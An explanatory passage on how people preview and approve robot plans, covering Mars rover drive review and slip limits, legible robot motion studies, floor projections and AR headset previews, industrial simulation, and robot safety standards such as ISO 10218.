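JPL doesn't appear to have announced any more AI-planned drives. In August, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still referred to the 2025 test, and *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing. In October, JPL wrote that rover planners on Earth select the waypoints.

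### The ripple called Purgatory

Opportunity's worst drive of its early years looked routine when it was planned. On 26 April 2005 (sol 446), the team planned a drive of about 90 metres across Meridiani Planum, a plain covered with low ripples of sand. The rover had safely crossed many of these ripples and made blind drives of more than 100 metres there.

After about 40 metres, Opportunity's wheels began to slip on a ripple about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 metres wide. The rover was driving backwards, which the team often did to spread lubricant through the wheels. According to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, the wheels kept turning far enough to have covered the remaining distance. The rover stopped because it detected that a turn at the end of the drive had gone wrong. Mars Daily reported that all four corner wheels had by then dug in by more than a wheel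 radius.

At the top speed for blind driving, the wheels would have taken about 24 minutes to turn through those last 50 metres. With the longest signal delay, a stop command sent as soon as someone saw the first slip would have arrived too late. The rover had limits on tilt, suspension angles and motor current, but evidently it exceeded none of them. Its position estimate didn't reveal the slip either, because it was based on counting wheel turns, and the wheels were spinning in place.

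The ripple's shape showed little sign of danger. If both sides were equally steep, they would have sloped at about 15 degrees on average, below the 20 degrees that Biesiadecki and colleagues give as an example limit for the onboard terrain check. They describe the ripple as "not a geometric hazard". A more detailed mesh would have shown the same harmless-looking shape.

Steve Squyres, who led the rovers' science team, told David in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that the team used blind driving only on terrain it considered very benign. He said this terrain seemed to qualify because the rover had driven over so many other dunes, but "there was something different about this dune that got us."

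A long run of safe crossings can still leave a substantial risk of getting stuck on the next drive. If a rover has crossed 300 ripples without trouble, the risk per ripple could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that risk, a drive across 30 ripples has a 26% chance of getting the rover stuck on at least one. The real figures for Meridiani aren't known, and the ripples weren't a random sample, but the drivers' confidence was based on this kind of experience.

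The team spent more than a week designing and running tests before it tried to free Opportunity from the ripple, which it named Purgatory. In an early attempt, the rover moved forward only 2.8 centimetres and sank almost half a centimetre deeper, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). Engineers analysed the results before deciding whether to repeat the movement. The rover reached firmer ground in early June, and JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) says the effort took more than five weeks.

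### A 40% limit stops the next one

After the escape, the team planned to avoid long blind drives on this terrain for a while and to keep to the troughs between ripples where possible. It also had the rover measure its slip at intervals, because continuous visual odometry would have made a 45-metre drive last four and a half hours. Opportunity drove blind for about five metres at a time, then used visual odometry to measure its slip and continued only if the slip was below a set limit. A rover that bogged down just after a check could spin its wheels for about five metres' worth of driving before the next check, compared with 50 at Purgatory.

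The limit proved useful on sol 603, in early October 2005. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the team had planned to drive 35 metres blind, with a slip check every five metres, and then 10 metres with AutoNav. Two sols earlier, the rover had covered 34 metres with no more than 2.5% slip, so the drivers had good reason to expect low slip again. After the first five metres, the onboard check measured 44.5% slip, which exceeded the 40% limit, and the rover stopped.

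The front wheels had sunk by only 4 to 5 centimetres. The drivers studied the rover's position and the terrain, then backed it up 5.3 metres onto solid rock on sol 605. The episode took a couple of sols. Nobody can know whether Opportunity would have become stuck if it had continued, but the slip alone justified stopping, and the drivers had not predicted it in their review.

As with any alarm, a lower threshold stops more dangerous drives but also more safe ones. In the hills Spirit was climbing, a 40% slip limit was too sensitive because the rover often slipped that much and still made progress. The team raised the limit so that the rover would stop only when it was barely moving. On sol 454, Spirit halted after detecting more than 90% slip. Its wheels had already dug in by nearly a wheel radius, and several rocks were about to fall into them. The drivers retreated and found another way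 up.

Other onboard checks can also raise false alarms. In November 2016, Opportunity stopped 85 centimetres into a 13-metre drive because its wheel motors were drawing more current than expected, a possible sign that the wheels were digging in. The cause was a steep slope, according to Mars Daily. Losing a day of driving is minor compared with spending five weeks stuck in a ripple, but frequent false alarms would leave a rover little time to explore.

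Onboard limits also can't guarantee that a rover will get out of soft ground once it has driven in. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, and the Martian winter disabled it in 2010.

### What the hours of review are good for

Reviewers are best at catching errors that appear in the material they review, such as an arm movement that ends in a collision, a mistyped speed or a route too close to a visible rock. Unlike a driver who has two seconds to judge a line on a screen, they have time to replay the animation, measure the rock and ask a colleague.

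People also learn quickly from a single bad experience. After Spirit drove through loose sand and rocks on sol 339, a potato-sized rock jammed one of its wheels and took a week to remove. When the rover reached similar ground more than 100 sols later, the drivers told it to check for slip, and that check stopped it on sol 454. Changing the flight software to recognise the terrain would have taken months.

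More review time helps much less when the planners need information that the rover hasn't yet gathered. They can't know exactly where a long AutoNav drive will end, so they can't tell whether the next metre is clear. On sol 147, they commanded Spirit to make a short final movement only if its onboard terrain check found the ground safe. The check found a rock, so Spirit didn't make the movement. Similarly, another hour studying the pictures from sol 399 probably wouldn't have helped the drivers predict which of Spirit's two slopes would give way.

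Reviewers can still reduce the risk from soil they can't predict by choosing a plan that depends less on it. The log from Opportunity's sol 789 gives an example. The team had intended to drive about 20 metres through small, soft ripples, then cross a larger one at a narrow low point. The driver realised that the rover would slip by an unknown amount and then have to hit a small target. If it missed, it could get stuck as it had at Purgatory. Visual odometry could have corrected the course, but the rover would have run out of time before reaching the larger ripple. The driver chose a shorter drive along the trough to a patch of bare rock, which the scientists wanted to examine anyway.

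## Robot motion designed to show its goal early

Mars rover drivers can study a simulated drive for hours, but someone working beside a robot arm has only seconds and is usually watching the arm. Projectors and headsets can display the robot's plan, and the start of a movement can also preview the rest.

Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. The direct path heads almost straight at both cups, so an onlooker can't tell which one the robot will take until its hand has nearly arrived. If the hand swings out to the right first, the path is longer but the goal becomes clear much sooner.

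In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) called the direct reach predictable and the curved one legible. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. If there is only one cup on the table, the direct reach is both. With two cups close together, making the reach more legible makes it less predictable.

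In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare motion that shows its goal early with legible handwriting. People take extra care to write legibly for others, but nobody expects such care in a friend's diary.

### Inferring the goal from half a movement

The method assumes that observers expect robots to be efficient. A cost function C gives every path a number that is higher for less efficient paths. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, which gives a straight line at constant speed the lowest value.

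When the arm has moved from its start S to a point Q, the model works out how much of a detour that movement would be on the way to each possible goal G. The probability that the observer assigns to G is proportional to

P(G) · exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)])

P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to goal G before the arm moved. C(S→Q) is the cost of the motion so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of the remaining motion to G, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G this way instead of by the lowest-cost path.

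Suppose the minimum cost of reaching either cup from the start is 10, and the observer initially considers the cups equally likely goals. The movement so far has cost 5, and the lowest possible remaining cost is 5.2 for the right cup and 6.2 for the left. The total would be 10.2 for the right cup, which is 0.2 above the minimum, and 11.2 for the left, which is 1.2 above it. The likelihoods are exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−1.2) = 0.30, so the right cup has a probability of 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30) = 0.73.

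If the hand swings wider, the movement so far might cost 5.3, with another 5.1 needed to reach the right cup or 7.4 to reach the left. The total cost of reaching the right cup rises only from 10.2 to 10.4, but the probability that it is the goal rises to 0.91.

### Scoring a path and limiting exaggeration

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G* during the movement:

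legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement. A typical choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration. For example, a four-second reach sampled at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an observer watching a direct path assigns the true goal probabilities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.95, the path scores 0.61. A curved path with probabilities of 0.50, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.98 scores 0.71. The two paths are almost equally clear at three seconds, so most of the difference in score comes from the samples at 1 and 2 seconds.

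To find a legible path, the software starts with the direct one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The result looks like the way animators exaggerate movement to make a character's actions clear, although the researchers didn't program the exaggeration in.

However, the formula doesn't account for the cost of the motion so far, which is the same for every goal and cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. If the arm had added 50 units of cost by looping round the room before it reached Q, the right cup would still have a probability of 0.73. The score therefore doesn't penalize ever wider curves, even though they would make a real observer start to wonder whether the robot was broken.

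In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limit how much a robot can exaggerate its motion. The software may raise a path's legibility score only while the cost of the whole path stays at or below a maximum, β. The formula doesn't determine β, so researchers have to find a value by testing paths on people.

### Videos and tea orders

In the first experiment, 432 people recruited online watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a human or a two-armed robot called HERB reaching for one of two objects. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. This second group averaged 6.75 points with the legible path and 5.73 with the direct one, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small: the type of path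 explained about 2% of the variation in scores.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the limit on exaggeration from 10 to 320. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and a limit of 40 gave the highest average score. Scores didn't clearly fall beyond that, but participants watching the most exaggerated path tended to answer either very early or at the very end. The researchers then showed 90 other people only the first half of the movement. These viewers were less confident about the goal at a limit of 320 than at 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

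*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested the method on people working with a real robot. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders. The robot fetched a cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect ingredients from bins of the same colour. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of 18 were faster. Legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart. Twelve participants preferred legible motion to the alternatives.

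Total time to complete an order did not differ significantly, although 15 participants were quicker with legible motion. Some identified the cup early but looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. With only 18 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest time saving.

Participants also said the legible motion matched their expectations at least as well as the direct motion did. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, and thought they would have expected the legible motion because it had made the job easier. In an online follow-up, 16 people compared the two motions without having to infer a goal, and chose the direct one as the expected motion about 70% of the time. A worker's opinion that a robot moves "as expected" may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to work with.

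### Which side the robot will pass on

Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on more than where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot came the other way. The software made the robot's destination legible, made its passing side legible in one of three ways, or did neither.

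The researchers measured how early the person and robot settled on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. On average, they did so 1.63 seconds before their closest approach when the robot used the best method for showing which side it would pass on, 0.28 seconds before when its motion was not designed to be legible, and 0.08 seconds before when it was designed to show its destination. In a corridor the destination is already obvious, so a robot that signals it drives straight ahead.

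The best method also adapted to the person's movements and did more of the avoiding, so part of its advantage may have come from getting out of the way. But a version that kept to a randomly chosen side still achieved 1.22 seconds, which suggests that committing early is useful in itself. The robot moved at less than a third of the participants' walking speed, and faster robots would give people less time to react.

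Another 45 people did the task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The best method still gave 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.81 without legibility. Participants' ratings of the robot didn't differ significantly between methods, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

### When the observer expects something else

The inference formula works only if the cost function matches what people expect, which varies from person to person. In the video experiment, viewers found HERB's direct reach no more expected than its legible one. When the researchers asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different explanation. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

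*SLOT-V* (2022) warns that hand-designed observer models may be too simple for complex environments, and proposes learning them from data. Other researchers train the robot's movements directly, using diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path step by step. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this approach to adjust how strongly a path expresses its goal. Deciding how much expression a scene needs is hard. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), an earlier system called Legibility Diffuser ignored how ambiguous the scene was and needed manual tuning. A robot using such a system might exaggerate its reach for a cup even when it is the only one on the table.

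Extra goals can leave no room for exaggeration. If three cups stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a swerve to either side suggests a neighbouring cup. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the software bent the path much closer to an obstacle to make the goal clearer, which could alarm a person standing nearby. Obstacles also make it much harder to calculate the most efficient path from the robot's current position to a goal, especially for an arm with many joints.

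A swerve also doesn't help someone who can't see it. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) score legibility separately for each observer, using only the part of the path that the observer can see. With this scoring, a warehouse robot might delay its swerve until it comes out from behind a shelf.

A person who knows a robot's goal may still not be able to predict its next movement. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that abrupt replanning or jitter can surprise people. For a worker whose hand is near a robot arm, the arm's next few centimetres of movement may matter more than which cup it will pick up.

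### Clear movement towards the wrong goal

Legible motion shows which goal the robot has, but not whether that goal is right. If the tea robot misreads an order and reaches legibly for the blue cup, an observer can easily see which cup it is taking, but only someone who knows that the customer ordered the green one would know to object.

Observers can judge better when the goal is their own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms intended for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the software infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. In a simulation with 20 people and two targets in almost the same direction, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the software had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, where guessing would give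 50%, and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on its strength.

On a real robot arm, 15 people used 27% less control effort with legible assistance, but each reach took 11.1 seconds on average instead of 9.9. In the simulation, some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

A user who sees the arm heading for the wrong object could correct it early. But the researchers didn't directly test cases in which the software was confident and wrong, and they warn that legible assistance could make such an error harder to ignore. That might help the user notice the error, but correcting it could be difficult because the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the software becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the target.

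*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on catching errors. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could push it towards the right hole if it was about to fail. Depending on their group, participants saw the arm move in a direct, legible or misleading way over 64 trials. Legibility had no significant effect on how many failures people missed or how often they corrected the robot needlessly.

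With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. But the timing of the interventions suggests why an early signal might not have helped. With direct or legible motion, people typically intervened when only 4% to 16% of the path remained, and by then the goal of almost any movement is clear. In half of the planned failures, the arm was also heading for a spot near the correct hole, so an early swerve in roughly the right direction wouldn't have shown the mistake.

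The robot's competence mattered more. When it was set to succeed in only 25% of trials, people caught 89% of its failures and needlessly corrected 2% of its successes. When it was set to succeed in 75%, they caught 97% and needlessly corrected 10%. If the better robot had made people complacent, they would have caught a smaller share of its failures. The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. But even the better robot was set to fail in 25% of trials, which is often enough to keep a supervisor alert.

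## Floor projections, augmented reality and simulated motion for robots

A picture of a robot's plan can show a worker where the arm's elbow will go and what the robot will do after it takes a cup, while a legible swerve can show only which cup the arm will take. Designers project these pictures onto floors and tables, display them in headsets, and play them as simulations on a screen.

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers and sorts the 172 signals in them by what each one communicates. The forklift examples below are illustrations.

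| Kind of signal | Example on a driverless forklift | Signals in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | A line on the floor marks the route ahead | 93 |
| State | A light shows whether the truck is moving or has a fault | 39 |
| Instruction | A message asks somebody to move a pallet | 27 |
| Attention | A beep makes people look before the truck sets off | 13 |

Only the motion signals are plan previews, but some state signals also help a person check a plan. Twelve of the state signals show what the robot has perceived around it, for instance by highlighting objects it has detected.

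The review also sorted signals by viewer. More than half (94) were for observers, who supervise the robot and must be ready to step in. Another 37 were for collaborators, who share a task with it, and the rest were for people working or walking nearby. Most of the experiments below, however, measured how fast people worked or how comfortable they felt, rather than how well they supervised the robot.

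### A forklift that draws its route on the floor

Driverless trucks have carried goods along fixed routes for decades, using blinkers to signal turns. Newer ones choose their own routes, so workers can't learn where to expect them. Chadalavada (2016), in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments*, mounted a projector on a robotic forklift to draw a green line on the floor for the planned path and white lines around the space the truck would need. The truck didn't wait for anyone to approve the path, but pedestrians could use the line to decide where to walk.

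Thirteen people walked towards the truck, which drove at no more than 0.6 metres per second, and turned aside when they no longer felt comfortable. When the truck drove straight, they turned aside at an average of 2.01 metres with the projection and 1.40 metres without it. When it made a sharp turn, the averages were 1.81 metres with the projection and 1.45 metres without it. Average ratings of qualities such as predictability and reliability were 53% higher with the projection on the straight route and 65% higher on the turn.

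Chadalavada had expected people to come closer to the truck if they could see its route. They kept their distance instead, and Chadalavada suggested this was because they could plan ahead. But every participant first met the truck with the projector off, so practice may explain some of the change. Pascher and colleagues describe a later study in which projections let people choose safer routes and get closer to the robot without triggering safety stops. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of whether people understood the plan.

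A second version of the display showed where a person would cause the truck to brake. Red marked the floor the truck would occupy in the next two seconds, and it made an emergency stop if anyone stepped there. Green extended this to the next five seconds, and the truck slowed to 0.05 metres per second if anyone was in that zone. At full speed, the zones reached about 1.2 and 3 metres ahead. Green is a questionable choice because people usually take it to mean safe, and the truck was about to drive over that floor.

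Fourteen people compared meeting this version of the truck with meeting another person, both in a corridor and at a junction. They rated the truck's communication about as highly as the person's, but rated its reliability lower, by 1.0 point in the corridor and 1.57 points at the junction on a 0-to-7 scale. None of the experiments tested whether people would notice if the truck projected a route that led into a pallet.

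How well people can see a floor projection also depends on the building's lighting. Chadalavada found that brightness and coverage limited the projection, and tilting the projector to cover more floor left an unlit strip next to the truck. A projector that spreads 700 lumens over 3.5 square metres adds 200 lux. On a floor already lit at 200 lux, a white line is twice as bright as its surroundings. Beside an open loading door that lets in 10,000 lux, the projector adds only 2%, and the line is barely visible.

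Chadalavada calibrated the projector by hand with a tape measure, adjusting the image until a projected grid had 15-centimetre squares. That calibration holds only while the projector stays at the same angle to a flat floor. If the projector is 2 metres up and lights a point 3 metres ahead, the point moves by about 11 centimetres when the truck pitches by one degree as it brakes. If the floor is 5 centimetres higher than expected, the point lands 7.5 centimetres too close. These errors are tolerable for a pedestrian who needs to know which aisle the truck will enter, but not for a supervisor judging whether it will clear a rack by 10 centimetres.

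If a truck changes its route late to avoid a pallet, a worker who has just stepped off the old projected line may be standing on the new one. The projector can redraw the line at once, but the worker still has to notice the change and move again.

### Still and moving cues on a shared table

Designers also have to choose between marking a robot's destination and showing its whole movement. Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor (2023) tested both in *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues*, in which 22 people sorted cubes at a table with a robot arm. Each person had to move 12 cubes while the robot moved six.

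Each participant worked under four conditions in random order: no projection, a red half-disc that appeared for one second at the robot's next cube, an animated arm on the table that moved one second ahead of the real one, and the disc and animation together. The robot never waited for approval, so participants had to keep out of its way.

Without projection, people finished an average of 7.1 seconds after the robot, compared with 1.2 seconds with both cues. The disc alone reduced the gap by 56%, while the animation alone made no significant difference. The disc and the animation did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. People also reported 37% less mental demand and 48% less frustration with both cues than with none.

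The researchers also calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one series of events helps to predict another:

TE = H(Yₜ | past Y) − H(Yₜ | past Y, past X)

H is uncertainty, Y records when the person picked up cubes, and X records when a cue appeared or the robot stopped to pick up a cube. TE is positive if knowing X makes the person's next pick easier to predict. It was 0.0130 for the disc alone and 0.0148 for the animated arm when the disc was also present. The paper describes the animation alone as more influential than the real robot without projection, but it reports a lower TE for the animation (0.0086) than for the robot (0.0097). The lower value fits the finding that the animation alone didn't significantly speed people up.

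The experiment included no wrong targets, so it didn't test error detection, although the set-up could have done so very well. A laptop screen showed which cubes belonged to the robot, so a disc beside one of the person's cubes would have revealed a mistake immediately. Like the tunnel in Grunwald's aircraft display, the laptop gave people something independent to compare the plan with.

### Approving an arm's motion in a headset

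*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses Microsoft's HoloLens headset to draw the future positions of a robot's arm over the wearer's view of the real robot. The study included faulty plans.

The headset wearer drags a life-size virtual robot into line with the real one, then places a virtual gripper where the real gripper should end up. When the wearer says "plan", software calculates a path and the headset displays it. The robot waits until the wearer says "move". If the wearer dislikes the path, they can ask for another, which will almost certainly be different because the planner uses randomness.

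The experiment tested only whether people could tell if the arm would hit anything. Thirty-two participants each judged the same 14 recorded motions over a table of blocks. Half the motions led to a collision, but participants didn't know the proportion. They judged the motions in the headset, on a monitor where they could turn the view with a mouse, and with no preview. Without a preview, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

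| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 11.95 s |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.39 s |
| No preview, arm moving | 60% | 0.79 | Not comparable |

Sensitivity separates the ability to tell good plans from bad ones from a general tendency to reject:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who rejects 80% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Someone who guesses or rejects everything has a d′ of about zero.

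The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than having no preview. Participants complained that moving the view with a mouse was cumbersome, and a third of them liked being able to walk round the robot. The headset also cut the time per judgement by 38% compared with the monitor. (An earlier version, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, gave the saving as 62%, but that is the share of the time that remained.)

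This is good evidence that a headset makes collisions easier to see, but people still misjudged about one motion in four. If they misjudged sound and faulty plans equally often, people checking 100 plans, five of them faulty, would approve about one faulty plan and reject about 23 sound ones. Factory workers would soon tire of so many false alarms. The error rate in real use could be higher or lower, because participants faced no penalty for mistakes and knew they were looking for collisions. They also saw the same motions in every condition and always started with no preview, so practice may have exaggerated the benefit of both displays over having none.

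The headset's image drifted by several centimetres during long use, enough to make a collision look like a near miss. The headset also couldn't hide a virtual arm behind a real object, so an arm that would pass behind a block appeared in front of it. The original HoloLens's field of view is about 30 degrees wide, or only about 80 centimetres at a distance of 1.5 metres, so a wearer standing close has to view the path one section at a time.

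The path appeared as a trail of separate arm positions. The researchers had tried an animation, but people needed to watch it several times. A trail lets people see the whole motion at once, though the arm could hit a block between two displayed positions. The plan can also go out of date while the robot waits. If somebody moves a block after the software calculates the path, the wearer has to notice that the approved path now runs through it.

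### Simpler pictures of an arm's path

In a more recent study, *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues compared ways of drawing such a path. Six people watched a robot arm move a mock ultrasound probe towards a table that stood in for a patient's bed. The arm moved in stages and waited for the user to press a start button before each stage.

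Participants preferred arrows to spheres or full-size copies of the probe. The copies hid part of the real scene. The spheres were the easiest to understand, averaging 4.67 out of 5, but scored only 2.5 for perceived safety, perhaps because they didn't show direction. Half the participants thought displays of the arm's progress were unnecessary. The study had only six participants, none of them clinicians, so these results are early indications at best. The arm also followed a correct path each time, so participants never had to catch an error when pressing the button.

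Schreiter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gruenefeld and others that measured performance as well as preference. It compared a line showing a robot arm's path, a virtual copy of the arm, and a cylinder. With the cylinder, people predicted the arm's next movement most accurately and moved their heads least. For someone trying not to be hit, a rough outline of the space to avoid may be more useful than a detailed copy of the arm.

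### Sharing a workstation with a drone

A drone is harder to follow than a robot arm because it can go anywhere in the room. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) explored headset displays for people working near a drone. According to Wei (2019), a university presentation about the study with the same title, 60 participants had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with a drone. If the drone came to their station, participants had to move at least two metres away and wait. The drone didn't need participants' permission to approach, so a preview was useful mainly for choosing when and where to work.

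The participants were divided evenly into five groups. One group wore the headset without added graphics, so discomfort from the headset couldn't explain the differences. The other four saw different displays:

- lines and spheres marking the route and stops, with timers for the drone's arrival and departure
- an arrow that flew ahead of the drone and left a trail
- a large eye, drawn over the drone, that looked towards the next stop
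- a radar-like map showing where the drone was relative to the wearer

The first three displays significantly improved efficiency. People found the route with timers the clearest, and it was the only display that showed a worker how long a station would stay free. The map may have helped less because it showed where the drone was but not where it was going.

VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a reprinted interview with Dan Szafir, one of the researchers, describes two designs that failed in early tests. A path on the floor did not show the drone's height, and virtual walls around its route cluttered the view as they appeared and vanished. The eye was a successful design, but one participant who understood it well enough wrote that it "made me very nervous".

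A motion-tracking system gave the headset the drone's position. In a warehouse without one, the displayed route would be only as accurate as the drone's own estimate of its position. The task also gave participants no reason to ask whether the drone was heading for the right station. The results therefore support using such displays to coordinate work, but provide little evidence about using them for supervision.

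### Simulated runs before an industrial robot moves

The person checking a simulated run is usually an engineer at a screen, and the real robot does nothing until somebody transfers the program to it. The engineer builds a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings and runs the program on it. The software can report collisions, points the arm can't reach, and how long each cycle takes. As with the Mars rovers, the engineer can pause, replay and correct the plan.

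These simulations can still be useful, despite the monitor's poor results in Rosen and colleagues' experiment. Participants had to spot collisions by eye, against a rough depth-camera scan of the table. Industrial software can calculate the distance between the model arm and every modelled object, and find a collision that a person would miss from any viewpoint. The engineer's time is then better spent checking the model, which may omit a hose or show a clamp where it stood last week.

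Small errors in alignment matter too. If the real robot's base is turned by 0.2 degrees relative to the model, the tool is off by 7 millimetres at a reach of 2 metres. That could ruin a weld or hit a fixture even though the simulation was free of collisions. So engineers usually follow the simulation with a slow run on the real machine to compare the motion with the real surroundings. They traditionally run it at no more than 250 millimetres per second, holding a switch that stops the arm when released.

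Approving a simulated motion is harder when the robot's surroundings are unfamiliar. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, remote operators guided robots through disaster tasks such as opening a door and turning a valve. At the 2015 Finals, the operator typically marked the valve in the robot's sensor data, and software then planned a motion and showed a translucent robot performing it on the screen. The real robot moved after the operator approved the motion.

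The leading teams differed in how much control they gave their operators. According to The Robot Report, second-placed Team IHMC let its operator take control when the robot seemed stuck or predicted a problem, and third-placed Tartan Rescue used a similar method. Fourth-placed NimbRo had nine people control its robot more directly, one of them wearing a virtual-reality headset.

Analysts who collected the teams' own accounts of what went wrong concluded that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They recommended training, practice, and software that detects and prevents operators' mistakes. This finding weakens the case for relying on an operator's approval as the main safeguard, because operators also caused faults. A simulated motion can show that the robot's hand will miss the valve, but it may not show that the operator has skipped a step or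 left the robot in the wrong mode.

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' interfaces with their task attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work between operator and robot, and when their displays combined data from several sensors in more than one frame of reference. Teams also differed in their robots and practice, so the comparison can't show how much approving simulated motions contributed to their results. The finding about displays does fit with the headset users' preference for looking at a planned motion from several sides.

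### What factories use, and what the safety rules cover

Simulation is the most established of the three techniques in factories. Projected routes and headset previews are much less common, although many forklifts carry a simpler signal, a lamp that shines a blue spot on the floor a few metres ahead. The spot warns people that a forklift is coming but doesn't show where it will turn.

The best choice of display depends on who needs to see it. *Augmented Reality and Robotics* (Suzuki, Karim and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 460 papers, notes that headsets can draw detailed three-dimensional graphics, while projectors fixed in a room let several people see the same picture but work only in that room. A projector on the robot moves with it, and people nearby need no equipment, which makes it a better fit for a warehouse with visitors. Headsets also have a supply problem, since Microsoft stopped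 making the HoloLens in 2024.

Although there are many papers on these displays, the evidence in them is limited. De Pace, Manuri and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Augmented Reality Interfaces for Collaborative Industrial Robots*, found that augmented reality was faster than traditional approaches and that users liked it more. But they also scored each of the 63 papers they reviewed for the quality of its testing, and 31 scored zero.

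A robot that shares space with workers needs safeguards that work even when nobody is looking. De Pace and colleagues list four recognised methods. The robot can stop while a person is in the shared area, move only when a person guides it by hand, slow down as a person approaches, or limit its force so that contact does not cause injury.

The main international standard for these safeguards is ISO 10218, now in a new 2025 edition. According to ISO (2025), Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete application, from integration and commissioning to maintenance and removal. IBF Solutions reports that the European Union published references to both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching requirements of EU machinery law. Driverless forklifts come under a separate standard.

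The new edition is stricter about safety functions, the parts of a control system that must work to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 requires more than 20, up from just a few in 2011. ANSI lists other changes, including two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, a maximum-force test for the lower class, cybersecurity requirements, and rules for robots that work alongside people.

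Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail. The 2011 edition generally called for performance level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and for a design in which no single fault disables the function. By comparison, headset users misjudged a quarter of the planned motions they saw. The two figures measure different things, but they show why a factory can't count a worker's reading of a display as a safety function.

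The calculation for a robot that slows or stops as people approach makes the same point. In simplified form, the minimum distance between person and robot is

S = vₚ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + dₛ + margin

Here vₚ is the person's speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed, tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and tₛ and dₛ are the time and distance the robot needs to stop. The margin covers sensor errors and an outstretched arm. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, the distance is 0.89 metres plus the margin. The formula has no term for whether the person has seen a warning, so a floor projection doesn't allow the robot to come any closer.

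Chadalavada's forklift also braked independently of its projector, using laser scanners to detect people and trigger the brakes. The coloured zones it projected could still save time, because a worker who can see where the truck will brake can walk round that area instead of making the truck stop.

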